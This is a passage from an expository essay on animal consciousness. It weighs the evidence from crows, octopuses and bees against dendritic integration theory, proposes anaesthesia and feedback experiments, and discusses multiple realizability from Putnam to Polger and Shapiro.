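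### How far the crow data should move a sceptic

People who agree on the evidence can still disagree about how strongly it supports a conclusion. A calculation with made-up numbers shows where they disagree about crows.

Suppose someone gives the strong reading of DIT a probability of 30% before hearing about the crow recordings, in which neurons matched the crow's answer rather than the light on the screen. They need to estimate two more probabilities: how likely such recordings would be if the strong reading were true, and how likely they would be if it were false. Write S for the strong reading and D for the data. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

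P(S given D) = P(S) × P(D if S) / [P(S) × P(D if S) + P(not S) × P(D if not S)]

Suppose the strong reading starts with a probability of 0.3, and the recordings had a probability of 0.6 if it is true and 0.8 if it is false. The recordings then lower the probability of the strong reading to 0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.8), or about 24%. If they had a probability of only 0.1 on the strong reading, its probability falls to about 5%.

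| Probability of the data if the strong reading is true | Probability if it is false | New probability of the strong reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 30% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 24% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 5% |

The dispute is mainly about the numbers in the first column. If the strong reading is true and crows have no layer 5 cells, the crows in the experiment were unconscious, so the number depends on how surprising it would be for an unconscious crow to detect a faint square, remember its answer and then apply a rule that depends on the colour of a cue. Someone impressed by blindsight will not find this very surprising and will choose a high number, while someone who thinks people can rarely do such tasks unconsciously will choose a low one.

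Blindsight doesn't settle the matter, because people with blindsight guess correctly but report seeing nothing, while the crow gives only one response. If its nod is like a person's guess, the crow may be unconscious, but if it is like a person's report, we have more reason to think that the crow saw the square. To measure directly how often unconscious animals pass the test, researchers would need many animals that they already knew to be unconscious, which is Michel's circle again.

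Adding more animals helps only a little, because the evidence from each isn't independent. Someone who learned that complex behaviour is often unconscious would have to discount the evidence from crows, octopuses and bees all at once. If the three were independent, and each had the probabilities 0.6 and 0.8, together they would reduce 30% to about 15%, so the actual reduction would be smaller.

People also start from different probabilities. For someone who starts at 90% for the strong reading, the crow data reduce that to 87% if the first number is 0.6, and to 53% if it is 0.1. Striedter (2016), in *Lack of neocortex does not imply fish cannot feel pain*, suspects that strong prior beliefs help explain why scientists draw opposite conclusions about animal feelings from essentially the same data.

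### The New York Declaration

On 19 April 2024, a conference at New York University launched the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness. The philosophers Kristin Andrews, Jonathan Birch and Jeff Sebo organised it. Quanta Magazine's *Insects and Other Animals Have Consciousness, Experts Declare* (2024) reported 39 signatories that day, and the number later rose to at least 480. The Declaration is about phenomenal consciousness, and its wording is stronger for some animals than for others:

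| Animals | What the Declaration finds |
|---|---|
| Mammals other than humans, and birds | "strong scientific support" for attributing conscious experience |
| Reptiles, amphibians and fishes | "at least a realistic possibility" of conscious experience |
| Many invertebrates, including at minimum cephalopods, insects, and crabs and their relatives | "at least a realistic possibility" of conscious experience |

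The declaration adds that it is irresponsible to ignore a realistic possibility of experience when making decisions that affect the animal. In *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness*, Andrews explains that a review paper would have given only its authors' opinions, while a declaration could show broad agreement on a "fairly conservative" position. She stresses that the declaration does not conclude that insects are obviously conscious.

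Lau doubts that the agreement is so broad. He points out in The Transmitter that some well-known researchers, such as Joseph LeDoux, are sceptical even about rodents. He also objects that the evidence behind the Declaration mostly concerns flexible behaviour, and blindsight shows that such behaviour can occur without experience. He thinks birds and non-human mammals are probably conscious, but that no one can yet measure this reliably. Ben-Yami objects that the Declaration relies on a confused concept of consciousness. In his view, the only coherent claim left is that animals see, hear and have sensations, which is too obvious to need a declaration.

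The list of names shows that many qualified people don't regard the lack of a cortex as decisive, but not what proportion of experts agree, because anyone with an advanced degree or other relevant expertise could sign and nobody counted those who chose not to. The signatories were also mostly responding to the same experiments, so their signatures aren't independent evidence, and all 480 may have made the same mistake if crows can do all this unconsciously.

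A defender of the strong reading could still accept the wording on octopuses and insects, because a "realistic possibility" can have a low probability. Someone who gave bees a 10% chance of being conscious might sign. The wording on birds is harder to accept, because strong support for experience in birds is strong evidence against that reading, unless birds have the cells after all. Christof Koch, who with Francis Crick had suggested a link between layer 5 cells and awareness, was among the first to sign.

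## What would count as a functional equivalent of dendritic integration

Someone who accepts that crows are conscious can keep much of DIT by adopting its functional reading, on which a creature is conscious only if something in it does the job that coupling does in mammals. To test this reading, researchers would need to describe that job in terms they could check against a crow's brain.

A functional equivalent of dendritic integration is hard to describe because coupling affects single neurons, circuits and the whole brain at once. In mammals, one mechanism produces all these effects, but another animal might produce them through separate mechanisms or produce only some of them.

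### The job at three levels

At the level of the cell, dendritic integration keeps two streams of input apart and lets one change the response to the other. An equivalent neuron would need two separate sites for combining inputs, and a link between them that can open and close. It wouldn't need a pyramidal shape or a calcium spike, as long as something else served as the link.

A circuit-level equivalent would strengthen a sensory signal when feedback from elsewhere in the brain supports it, but only when the animal is in the right state. It therefore also needs a state signal that controls how much effect the feedback has. In mammals, part of this state signal is chemical. *Apical Function in Neocortical Pyramidal Cells* (2018) explains that certain channels in the apical dendrites leak current, which isolates the tuft from the cell body. Noradrenaline, a chemical that increases with arousal,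 reduces the leak so that apical input can reach the cell body. A bee's circuit could do the same with different chemicals.

At the level of the whole system, a functional equivalent would have to let a signal spread widely and outlast the stimulus that caused it. The table gives examples of what would count as each kind of equivalent.

| Level | Crow | Octopus | Bee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | A neuron in the NCL responds more strongly to input on some branches when other branches are active, but not under anaesthesia | A neuron in the central brain does the same | A neuron in the mushroom bodies or central complex does the same |
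| Circuit | Feedback from the NCL strengthens responses in visual areas while the crow is awake | Feedback from the central brain strengthens responses in the optic lobes while the octopus is awake | Feedback from the central brain strengthens responses to a rewarded colour while the bee is awake |
| System | A visual signal spreads to the NCL and other areas and persists, but stays local in dreamless sleep | A visual signal spreads through the central brain and persists, but stays local in quiet sleep | A visual signal spreads to the mushroom bodies and central complex and persists, but stays local in sleep |

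A brain can have an equivalent at one level but not at another. Some finch neurons probably use calcium spikes, but there is no evidence that these spikes combine sensory signals with feedback. Conversely, several ordinary neurons could amplify a signal together even if none of them had two compartments. Activity could also spread through a waking brain because all its neurons were more excitable, without any special role for feedback.

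### A toy model of coupling

A simple equation makes the circuit's job more precise. Let b be the sensory input to a neuron and a the feedback. Let c be the coupling, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and let g be the gain, which sets how strongly feedback can amplify. The neuron's firing rate, r, is then:

r = b(1 + g·c·a)

Suppose b = 10, a = 1 and g = 2. With full coupling, r = 10 × (1 + 2) = 30. With no coupling, r = 10, so the neuron still responds to sensory input but feedback no longer affects it. Anaesthetics have roughly this effect on layer 5 neurons. The threefold increase with full coupling resembles how apical input turns a single spike into a burst of three.

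The equation doesn't refer to dendrites, and two ordinary neurons or a few lines of code could produce the same numbers. One neuron could fire at a rate of 20 only when the sensory signal, the feedback and the state signal arrive together. A second neuron could add this to the sensory signal of 10 and fire at 30. If either the feedback or the state signal is missing, the second neuron fires at 10.

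A home alarm could too. Suppose its controller triples the sensitivity of the hall motion sensor when a window has just opened, but only if someone has armed the system. Here a is the open window, b is the motion, and c is the arming switch.

The model leaves out an effect that real neurons show. When b is 0, r is 0 however strong the feedback is. But when Suzuki and Larkum stimulated only the far ends of the apical dendrites in awake mice, the cells fired. Phillips and colleagues call this mode of operation "apical drive", to distinguish it from amplification. We can add it to the model with a term for the strength of the drive, d:

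r = b(1 + g·c·a) + d·c·a

If d = 5, feedback alone now produces a firing rate of 5 in a coupled cell and 0 in a decoupled one. The mouse experiment is therefore good evidence that anaesthetics block a link between the compartments. It is less direct evidence about amplification, which researchers can measure only by comparing the response to both inputs together with the response to each one alone. Amplification may still have contributed to the firing, because a neuron in an awake brain always receives some other input.

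Drive may also matter for experience. People have vivid dreams with very little sensory input, which would be hard to explain if the job were only to amplify signals from the senses. Phillips and colleagues suggest that imagery and thought involve a form of apical drive, and link different modes to different mixtures of noradrenaline and acetylcholine, another chemical involved in arousal. Both are low in deep sleep, but in REM sleep, when people often dream, acetylcholine is high and noradrenaline is minimal. A good description of the job should therefore allow for signals that start inside the brain.

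Multiplication also only approximates what apical input does. *Apical Function in Neocortical Pyramidal Cells* gives the example of an ambiguous symbol that people read as B when it appears between A and C, but as 13 when it appears between 12 and 14. The neighbours affect how people interpret the symbol, but they don't make anyone see a symbol where there is none. In the toy model, a firing rate of 20 could result from a sensory input of 20 without feedback, or from an input of 10 with feedback of 0.5. The output therefore mixes information about input and feedback, whereas a true amplifier should transmit little information about the feedback.

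### The specificity problem

The philosopher Henry Shevlin discusses the general form of this difficulty in *Non‐human consciousness and the specificity problem* (2021). Researchers develop theories of consciousness by studying people, and other creatures are unlikely to have exactly the same architecture, so applying a theory to them requires deciding how much of the human detail to keep. Shevlin's *Consciousness, machines, and moral status* gives the example of global neuronal workspace theory. If the theory requires only that a system share information widely, quite simple systems might be conscious. If it also requires working memory or the ability to report, far fewer would be.

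The table applies four descriptions of coupling's job, from the most detailed to the least, to a mouse, a crow and the home alarm.

| Description of the job | Mouse | Crow | Home alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calcium spikes link the two compartments of layer 5 pyramidal neurons | Yes | No | No |
| A state signal controls the link between two compartments of a neuron | Yes | Unknown | No |
| A state signal controls how much feedback amplifies a sensory signal | Yes | Unknown | Yes |
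| Something combines two streams of signals | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All four descriptions are true of the mouse, so we can't use experiments on mice to determine which one matters for consciousness. The most detailed description rules out the crow, but there is no evidence that the details the crow lacks matter. The broader descriptions also fit a device that almost nobody thinks is conscious.

The functional reading states only a necessary condition for consciousness, so an alarm could meet it without being conscious. But almost everything meets a description this broad, so finding that a crow does tells us little. The alarm is a more serious problem for the argument that a crow is conscious because it has an equivalent of coupling. That argument requires such an equivalent to be sufficient for consciousness, in which case the alarm would be conscious too.

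SelfAwarePatterns' *The specificity problem* (2022) summarises several responses to the specificity problem that Shevlin considers. Conservatism counts a system as conscious only if it has most or all of what the theory describes in humans. Applied to DIT, this leads back to the strong reading, or close to it. Liberalism accepts any system that fits the theory's general idea. Shevlin illustrates where this leads with a network of computers that exchange messages to synchronise their clocks. The network shares information across the whole system in a very simple way, but few people would call it conscious.

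Incrementalism treats consciousness as a matter of degree, so a crow with an equivalent circuit but no equivalent cells might be less conscious than a mouse. This avoids drawing a sharp line, but many people think a creature either has experiences or doesn't, however faint or simple they are. It also isn't clear why sharing more of a mouse's machinery should give the crow more experience, rather than give us more confidence that it has any.

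The philosopher Peter Carruthers defends rejectionism, the view that there is no fact about whether other animals are conscious. *The Negative Semantic Argument*, on The Brains Blog, gives the reasoning. In people, a signal either reaches the threshold for broadcasting across the brain or it doesn't. Other animals have systems that receive something like a broadcast, but these are only more or less similar to ours, and nothing determines how similar they must be for the animal to count as conscious.

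*Global workspace theory and animal consciousness* objects that this argument treats two of our intuitions inconsistently. One is that consciousness doesn't come in degrees, and the other is that there is always a fact about whether a creature has it. Carruthers treats the first as immune to revision by science but expects us to give up the second. The paper also suggests that consciousness may depend on a core broadcast mechanism, so differences in what receives the broadcast might not matter. A defender of DIT could similarly argue that the core is a switch controlling the effect of feedback, and that the other details aren't essential.

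Birch reaches a conclusion closer to Carruthers's, but starts by supposing that consciousness is a physical property that we can identify only by investigation, not by analysing the concept. If several properties always occur together in conscious people, but some occur without the others in other animals, then Birch argues that it is indeterminate which of them "phenomenal consciousness" refers to. The four descriptions in the table follow this pattern, because all of them fit the mouse but not all fit the crow.

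Shevlin proposes combining theories with markers. Researchers would first use behavioural markers, such as the ability to learn that a reward has moved from one option to another, to identify animals that might be conscious. They would then examine those animals' nervous systems for the mechanisms that theories describe. For example, most people don't think that lancelets, which are simple marine animals, are conscious, but if lancelets showed some of the markers, researchers would study their nervous systems more closely.

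This procedure makes a broad description of coupling less of a problem, because a home alarm would fail the first step. But it doesn't determine how detailed the description should be at the second step. SelfAwarePatterns also objects that the procedure seems to assume consciousness can't arise from an architecture unlike ours. If a bee showed every marker but had nothing resembling coupling, it might be conscious in some other way, in which case the functional reading would be false.

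### Where a description could stop

One option is to require that the integration happen within a single cell, where the evidence from anaesthesia is most specific. But if each layer 5 neuron in a mouse were replaced with a group of ordinary neurons that received the same signals and produced the same output, activity would spread as before. On DIT's own account of why coupling matters, the mouse should therefore still be conscious. The single-cell requirement makes sense only if processes inside the neuron matter in themselves, a possibility that Aru, Larkum and Shine raise but don't establish.

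Researchers could discard details that vary among conscious mammals, such as the exact length of a dendrite, but this wouldn't show which of the shared features are essential to consciousness. If neurons always decouple, feedback weakens and activity spreads less when mammals lose consciousness, comparing mammals won't reveal which of these changes is essential.

One could also define a functional equivalent at the level of the whole system, requiring only that activity spread and sustain itself. This is a natural choice because DIT associates such activity with consciousness, but it would leave little of DIT. Global neuronal workspace theory also requires activity to spread, so finding this in a crow would give no particular reason to credit dendritic integration.

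A functional equivalent seems most usefully described as a mechanism in which a state signal controls how much feedback amplifies other signals, and this control determines whether activity spreads and persists. This description links the circuit to the system and keeps DIT's explanation of why coupling matters, but leaves out how mammals happen to achieve it. A brain would not qualify if feedback had no effect on the spread of activity, or if activity spread in the same way in every state. An elaborate alarm network could still qualify, so this can only be a necessary condition for consciousness.

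The other descriptions still matter even if this is the one we test. A crow with both two-compartment neurons and the right circuit would resemble a mouse more closely than a crow with only the circuit, so someone unsure which details matter should consider having both stronger evidence of consciousness.

### Anaesthesia in flies

Anaesthesia weakens feedback in people too. *Preferential Inhibition of Frontal-to-Parietal Feedback Connectivity* reports that in surgical patients, anaesthesia reduces the influence of the front of the brain on areas further back more than it reduces the reverse. Cohen, van Swinderen and Tsuchiya (2018), in *Isoflurane Impairs Low-Frequency Feedback but Leaves High-Frequency Feedforward Connectivity Intact*, looked for the same effect in fruit flies.

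The reanalysis used recordings of 13 flies from *Local Versus Global Effects of Isoflurane Anesthesia on Visual Processing* (Cohen, Zalucki and colleagues, 2016). Each fly was tethered and could walk on a floating ball. A row of 16 electrodes from the edge of its eye to the centre of its brain measured local field potentials. Isoflurane at 0.6% stopped the flies from reacting to puffs of air.

To estimate the direction in which signals travelled, Cohen and colleagues used a statistical method called Granger causality. If the past activity of one area improves predictions of another area's activity, the method counts the first as influencing the second. They called influence from the optic lobe towards the centre feedforward (FF) and influence in the other direction feedback (FB), and compared them with an index:

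(FF − FB) / (FF + FB)

The index is negative when feedback is stronger. For example, if feedforward is 2 and feedback is 3, the index is −0.2. If a drug halved both, the index would stay at −0.2, so a change in the index means the balance has shifted.

In awake flies, feedback was stronger than feedforward influence at low frequencies (0.1 to 5 Hz) and weaker at high frequencies (10 to 45 Hz). Isoflurane weakened both, but it changed the balance only at low frequencies, where feedback was no longer stronger. The paper's title is therefore slightly misleading, since feedforward influence at high frequencies weakened, and only its dominance over feedback stayed intact.

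This is a striking similarity between very different brains, but it doesn't establish that flies have an equivalent of coupling. In the toy model, feedback stops making a difference if either the coupling, c, or the feedback itself, a, falls to 0. Isoflurane reduced low-frequency activity more in the centre of the fly's brain than at the edge, so the centre may have sent less feedback. Cohen and colleagues mention a ferret study that raised the same possibility about feedback from the prefrontal cortex.

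The analysis also covered only 18 seconds of rest in each condition, with no visual stimuli, so it can't show whether the feedback amplified anything. Cohen and colleagues say they don't know whether these signals carried sensory information or expectations. Anaesthesia strengthens slow electrical activity in mammals but did not in the flies, so not all of its effects carry over from mammals.

### Anaesthesia in birds and octopuses

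Birds resemble mammals more closely in this last respect. In *Neurophysiology of Avian Sleep*, van der Meij, Martinez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2019) recorded from the hyperpallium of four pigeons during natural sleep and under isoflurane. The drug produced larger and more synchronized slow waves than dreamless sleep did, but they spread in a similar pattern, mainly through the parts that receive input from the thalamus. The thalamus may therefore help to produce both kinds of wave, but the researchers did not measure feedback separately. They describe the hyperpallium as made up of small, densely packed, star-shaped neurons without the long apical dendrites of the cortex, so an equivalent circuit is more likely there than an equivalent cell.

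Anaesthesia also changes which sounds a bird's brain responds to. Karino, George and colleagues (2016), in *Anesthesia and brain sensory processing*, played songs and artificial sounds to 16 anaesthetised female starlings and compared the results with earlier recordings from 10 awake ones. In awake birds, neurons in the main hearing area responded more to males' courtship trills during the breeding season, but anaesthetised birds showed no such seasonal change. Outside the breeding season, responses to artificial sounds were more common under anaesthesia (19.4%, against 5.6% in awake birds).

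The missing response to trills is what we would expect if anaesthesia stopped the rest of the brain from amplifying sounds that matter to the bird. But this doesn't explain the increased response to artificial sounds. In the toy model, reducing the coupling can only weaken a response, so the drugs must also have done something else, such as removing inhibition. The awake and anaesthetised birds were also different individuals.

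*Connectivity between nidopallium caudolateral and visual pathways in color perception* (Hsiao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) came closer to the fly study. The researchers flashed colours at anaesthetised zebra finches while recording from the NCL and from the entopallium, a visual area that receives input from the thalamus. Granger causality showed more influence from the entopallium to the NCL than in the other direction. If feedback from the NCL turned out to be relatively stronger in awake finches, the result would resemble the one in flies, but recordings from anaesthetised birds alone can't show this.

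The usual anesthetics for octopuses, magnesium chloride and ethanol, also suppress nerves outside the brain. Butler-Struben, Brophy and colleagues (2018) took the loss of outgoing signals in one such nerve as a sign of unconsciousness (*In Vivo Recording of Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Anesthesia Induction*). But researchers would have to record inside the brain to compare feedback with feedforward signals.

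Researchers would also need a way to keep the rest of the nervous system working. *Octopus 'hypnosis'* reports that gently holding an octopus mouth-up makes it go still but preserves local reactions in its arms. This could help them study the arms, but a still octopus may well be conscious. *The Use of Isoflurane and Adjunctive Magnesium Chloride Provides Fast, Effective Anaesthetization* describes giving common octopuses isoflurane through the water. Isoflurane could therefore be used in both octopuses and flies, although the magnesium chloride given to the octopuses would complicate the comparison.

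### An experiment on birds

A better test would control the feedback instead of inferring it from spontaneous activity. Crows are the obvious subjects because they can learn to report faint squares. Researchers could practise on pigeons, using the anaesthesia protocol for long operations in *Balanced anesthesia in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Serir, Tuff and colleagues, 2024). *Large-scale network organization in the avian forebrain* maps the pigeon's forebrain connections and could help researchers choose a visual area that receives feedback from the NCL.

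The experiment could go as follows:

1. Make neurons in the NCL sensitive to light, then shine light on the ends of their axons in the visual area. This produces feedback on demand.
2. Send a weak pulse through the visual part of the thalamus to imitate a sensory signal. Unlike a picture, this also works when the bird's eyes are closed.
3. Record the visual area's response to the pulse, the light and both together while the bird is awake, in dreamless sleep and under anaesthesia.
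4. In the awake bird, silence regions of the thalamus that might act as a gate, or block the types of receptor that coupling needs in mice, and repeat the measurements.
5. In each condition, check whether the activity spreads to the NCL and other areas and how long it lasts.

The table compares the toy model's predictions for the visual area with those of a circuit in which feedback simply adds to the sensory signal.

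| Input | Awake, if feedback amplifies | Awake, if feedback only adds | Anaesthetised, if the gate closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory pulse | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Feedback | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Both | 30 | 30 | 10 |

The response to both inputs together is 30 in either kind of awake circuit, so researchers need to test each input alone to tell the circuits apart. A real circuit might work partly in each way. Anaesthesia would probably also weaken the response to the sensory pulse, so the useful comparison is how many times larger the response becomes when feedback is added.

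The light would excite the axons directly, so a quieter NCL couldn't explain a loss of feedback, as a quieter centre might in the flies. Researchers would still have to check whether the anaesthetic had weakened the connections between the axons and their targets. For the last step, they could use a method from a mouse study, *Catecholamine modulation of frontal cortical ignition during wakefulness, sleep and anesthesia*, in which researchers stimulated the visual cortex with light and measured how strongly an area at the front of the brain responded in each state.

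If amplification disappeared and activity stopped spreading in sleep, under anaesthesia and when the gate was silenced, crows would have the equivalent that the functional reading requires. If activity stopped spreading but feedback amplification was unchanged, a theory based on broadcasting would explain the results better than DIT. Finding no amplification at all would be harder to interpret, because the researchers might have chosen the wrong visual area.

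The next step would be to relate activity in the circuit to what the crow reports. *Prestimulus feedback connectivity biases the content of visual experiences* describes a similar experiment with people, who looked at an image that could be seen as a face or a vase. Just before they reported a face, feedback from a face-processing area to the primary visual cortex was stronger than before they reported a vase. Signals in the opposite direction did not differ. In crows, researchers could test whether stronger feedback before a faint square makes the crow more likely to report it. They would also need to count false alarms, since feedback might only make the crow more willing to answer "seen".

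Researchers could also close the gate briefly during a trial. If closing it while the square was on the screen made the crow miss more squares, but closing it during the delay had no effect, the gate would probably be involved in seeing the square and not in remembering the answer. If the crow detected faint squares just as well with the gate closed throughout, a defender of the functional reading would have to look for the equivalent elsewhere or argue that the crow detects the squares unconsciously.

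## Multiple realizability and what animal brains show about it

Looking for an equivalent of dendritic coupling in a crow makes sense only if different structures can produce the same kind of mental state. Hilary Putnam argued in 1967 that they can, using the octopus as one of his examples. Most philosophers of mind accepted this for decades, but critics have since asked what counts as the same mental state and what counts as a different structure.

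### Putnam's argument

Putnam argued against the identity theory, which holds that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state, just as water is H2O. In *The nature of mental states* (Putnam, 1975, a reprint of the 1967 paper), he argues that for pain to be a brain state, there would have to be a physical-chemical state that occurs in every creature in pain and could not occur in any creature unable to feel pain. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses would all have to share it, as would any extraterrestrials that feel pain.

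The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives the argument in this form:

1. Different physical kinds can realize at least some kinds of mental state.
2. If different physical kinds can realize a mental state, it is not identical to any one of them.
3. So some kinds of mental state are not identical to any one physical kind.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so most of the debate is about the first premise. Putnam needed only one example to support it, because the identity theory covered every mental state. If octopuses and mammals both get hungry, but hunger has a different physical basis in each, the theory is false. He admitted that the same physical state might have evolved twice, since octopuses and mammals separately evolved eyes with almost the same structure. But he thought it very unlikely that this had happened for every mental state. An identity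 theorist could define "the mammal's state or the octopus's state" as a single physical state, but Putnam dismissed this as ad hoc.

Putnam wrote that octopuses "certainly feel pain", which is more than the evidence establishes even now. Hunger is a safer example but a less useful one here, because we can define it by what it makes an animal do. If an octopus and a rat both search for food when they need it and stop when they are full, different brains can produce the same drive, but it doesn't follow that they can produce the same feeling.

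Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state, defined by how an organism's sensory inputs and internal states lead to other internal states and to behaviour. A creature capable of pain would need something like preferences, an ability to learn from experience and sensors that signal damage. He also required that the creature not divide into parts that each have this kind of organisation, so that a swarm of bees would not count as one thing in pain. On this definition, Putnam's own example, the octopus, could not feel pain as a whole if its central brain and each of its arms had preferences and learned separately.

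Dendritic integration theory (DIT) is not usually presented as an identity theory. But if experience were identical to the activity of coupled layer 5 pyramidal neurons, no creature could have one without the other, so the strong reading of DIT would be true. Putnam's argument therefore threatens both the identity claim and the strong reading. A crow that had experiences without this neural activity would be as good a counterexample as an octopus that did.

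David Lewis replied in 1969 that an identity between a mental state and a brain state can be specific to one kind of creature. Two different numbers can each be "the winning lottery number" if they won in different weeks. Similarly, pain could be one brain state in mammals and another in molluscs. Physicists already accept something like this for temperature, which is the average kinetic energy of the molecules in a gas but something slightly different in a solid.

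Lewis's reply fits the mammalian reading of DIT, since experience could be coupled layer 5 activity in mammals and something else in octopuses. But it doesn't explain what makes both states experiences. If they are both experiences because they have the same function, then Putnam was right that function is what makes a state mental.

### Coarse descriptions of minds and fine descriptions of brains

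In *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1997), Bechtel and Mundale argue that Putnam's example seems convincing because it describes minds coarsely and brains finely. They point out that human and octopus hunger are the same only if we ignore most of the details, such as which foods the animal looks for and how. If we ignored as much detail about their brains, those might count as the same too. If we instead attended to the details of both minds and brains, the two animals would differ in both. Either way, each kind of mental state would go with one kind of brain state. They developed the argument further in *Multiple realizability revisited* (1999).

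They also appeal to how neuroscientists work. In the early twentieth century, Korbinian Brodmann divided the human cortex into 47 areas based on their cells and layers, after comparing 55 species from 11 orders of mammals. He used the same numbers for what he took to be the same areas in different species. Researchers still study vision in macaques to learn about people, which would make little sense if macaque and human brains worked in unrelated ways.

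But these successes come from comparing mammals, which inherited much of their brain structure from a common ancestor. Shapiro (2008), in *How to Test for Multiple Realization*, argues that Bechtel and Mundale overlooked an assumption needed to test the hypothesis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks researchers should look for brains that produce similar abilities despite their differences, not structures with a shared origin. A macaque's visual cortex resembles ours, so studying it can't show whether a very different brain could do the same thing, but studying a crow or an octopus might.

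The warning about comparing descriptions at different levels of detail is still useful. "Has experiences" is a very coarse description of a crow, while "has calcium spikes in layer 5 neurons" is a very fine description of a mouse, so it would not be surprising if the first applied to more animals than the second. But matching the level of detail doesn't make the strong reading easier to defend, because that reading rules out any experience in a crow without layer 5 neurons, even experience very unlike ours.

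### When a difference counts

According to *The Case for Multiple Realization in Biology*, Shapiro held in 2000 that realizations must "differ in causally relevant properties", meaning properties that affect how they contribute to the ability. He counts a waiter's corkscrew and a winged corkscrew as two realizations of a corkscrew because they apply force to the cork differently, but not a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one, which remove corks in the same way.

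Polger and Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), turned this rule into four conditions. Things of types A and B are multiple realizers of some kind if:

1. one system of classification, S1, puts A and B in the same kind;
2. another system, S2, puts them in different kinds;
3. the factors that make S2 separate A from B are among the factors that make S1 group them together;
4. the relevant difference between A and B in S2 is distinct from the variation that S1 allows within a single kind.

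The Blog of the APA's *On Multiple Realization* (2017) illustrates these conditions with watches. Digital and analogue watches are the same kind of thing to someone who wants to know the time, but different kinds to a jeweller repairing them. The mechanisms the jeweller distinguishes are also what make each one a watch, so the pair meets the third condition. Two analogue watches whose minute hands differ slightly in length fail the fourth condition. An hourglass fails the first, because Polger and Shapiro don't think it is enough like a watch.

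An experiment on ferrets shows how strict the first condition can be. Researchers redirected the visual pathway of newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. The ferrets could still see but were worse at telling visual patterns apart. Polger and Shapiro conclude that the normal and rewired ferrets did not have the same ability, so the experiment is not an example of multiple realization.

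Shapiro had earlier posed a dilemma for anyone who claims to have found a case of multiple realization. If two things do a job in the same way, there is only one realization. If they do it in very different ways, they may have so little in common that any laws covering both are "numbingly dull", like the law that all mousetraps catch mice. There would then be little reason to treat them as one scientific kind.

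This second part of the dilemma is less convincing for experience than for mousetraps. We group mousetraps together because of what we use them for, and we could stop doing so. But if a crow and a person both have experiences, they have something important in common even if no interesting law covers both their brains.

Polger and Shapiro defend a "modest" identity theory, on which some mental kinds are identical to neural kinds and others may be multiply realized. *The Case for Multiple Realization in Biology* accepts their conditions for multiple realization as a useful starting point but argues that biology contains many more cases than they suggest.

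### The conditions applied to crows, octopuses and bees

To apply the conditions to animals, let S1 classify creatures by whether they have experiences and S2 by how their brains are built. The table compares each animal with a mammal.

| Condition | Crow | Octopus | Bee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Both have experiences | Probable, but disputed | Plausible, with the best evidence concerning pain | More disputed |
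| 2. Their brains are of different kinds | Yes, unless S2 considers only the basic circuit | Yes | Yes |
| 3. The difference is part of how each brain produces experience | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| 4. The difference goes beyond ordinary variation | Yes for the layout, unknown for the cells that matter | Yes | Yes |

Nobody can prove that the first condition is met, and Michel's circularity argument rests on this. But even someone certain that all three animals are conscious would have trouble showing that the third condition is met. Birds have clusters of neurons where we have layers, but this difference may matter as little to experience as the type of metal matters to how a corkscrew works. To find out, we would need to know which features of a crow's brain produce its experiences.

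Suppose crows are conscious and DIT is right about mammals. The neurons in the nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL) might have two compartments linked by something other than a calcium spike. This would be a weak example of multiple realization, much like making the same corkscrew from another metal. If several ordinary neurons together performed the function of one layer 5 neuron, the crow would be a better example. It would be better still if crows had no gate on feedback and activity spread through their brains in some other way.

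Finding a mechanism in crows that closely resembles dendritic coupling would do the most to support the functional reading of DIT, but it would also weaken the case for multiple realization. The closer the resemblance, the more reasonable it is to say that crows and mammals are conscious in the same way.

For octopuses, the second and fourth conditions are easy to meet, because their brains have neither a pallium nor a thalamus. The vertical lobe seems to subtract signals that coupling would amplify, but this counts towards the third condition only if the lobe helps produce an octopus's experiences.

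Klein and Barron think that bees and mammals are conscious because both brains build a model of the animal moving through its surroundings, and that only the organisation matters. But if the insect central complex and the mammalian midbrain build this model in the same way, they differ only in material, like the steel and aluminium corkscrews. Bees would be a case of multiple realization only if their brains built the model differently.

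### The dispute about bird brains

Polger and Shapiro apply their conditions to birds in *Bird Brains* (2017). They rely on the work of Harvey Karten, who began mapping the circuits of pigeon brains in the 1960s. Karten found that regions many anatomists had linked only to reflexes contained circuits resembling those of the mammalian cortex, as Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) recounts. Polger and Shapiro argue that if birds and mammals use the same circuit to do the same things, there is only one realization.

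Mallatt and Feinberg (2021), in *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness*, reply that the shared circuit of input, internal and output neurons is too simple to explain much. Lampreys, jawless fish with tiny brains, also have it but lack the higher mental abilities of birds and mammals. In more detailed diagrams, the bird and mammal circuits differ. The internal neurons of birds send more feedback to the other two types, especially the input neurons. Input neurons in the bird's dorsal ventricular ridge also send signals directly to the striatum, which helps select movements.

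Mallatt and Feinberg conclude that birds and mammals meet all four conditions, though they say only that the differences "could" meet the third and "probably" meet the fourth. They are right to be cautious, because they show that the circuits differ but not that the differences contribute to experience.

They also set aside several similarities, such as maps of the body and columns of fibres, because birds and mammals evolved them separately. This is a fair answer to Karten, whose argument relied on shared ancestry. But whether two mechanisms are the same doesn't depend on their history. If two companies independently invented the same corkscrew, both corkscrews would still remove the cork in the same way. The same point applies to the 2025 studies that found separate origins for the bird and mammal circuits.

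### What a conscious crow would refute

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes an early objection to arguments like Putnam's, that supposedly different realizers may share some wider physical or neural property. For example, the activity of coupled layer 5 neurons may be one form of feedback that amplifies signals under the control of a state signal. If a crow had experience without that activity, experience could not be identical to the activity. But experience could still be identical to the wider kind of feedback if the crow had that too.

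This is more than Putnam's ad hoc disjunction if researchers can define W without listing the animals they believe to be conscious, and if they could discover that a conscious animal lacks it. "Feedback that amplifies signals only when the animal is awake" meets both conditions, unlike "coupling in mammals or whatever crows have".

W would also have to be sufficient for experience. If an unconscious animal or machine had W, E and W would not be identical, although W could still be necessary. The identity claim is therefore harder to defend than the functional reading of DIT, which states only a necessary condition.

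Nieder names four features shared by the bird pallium and the mammalian cortex that may make both suitable for consciousness:

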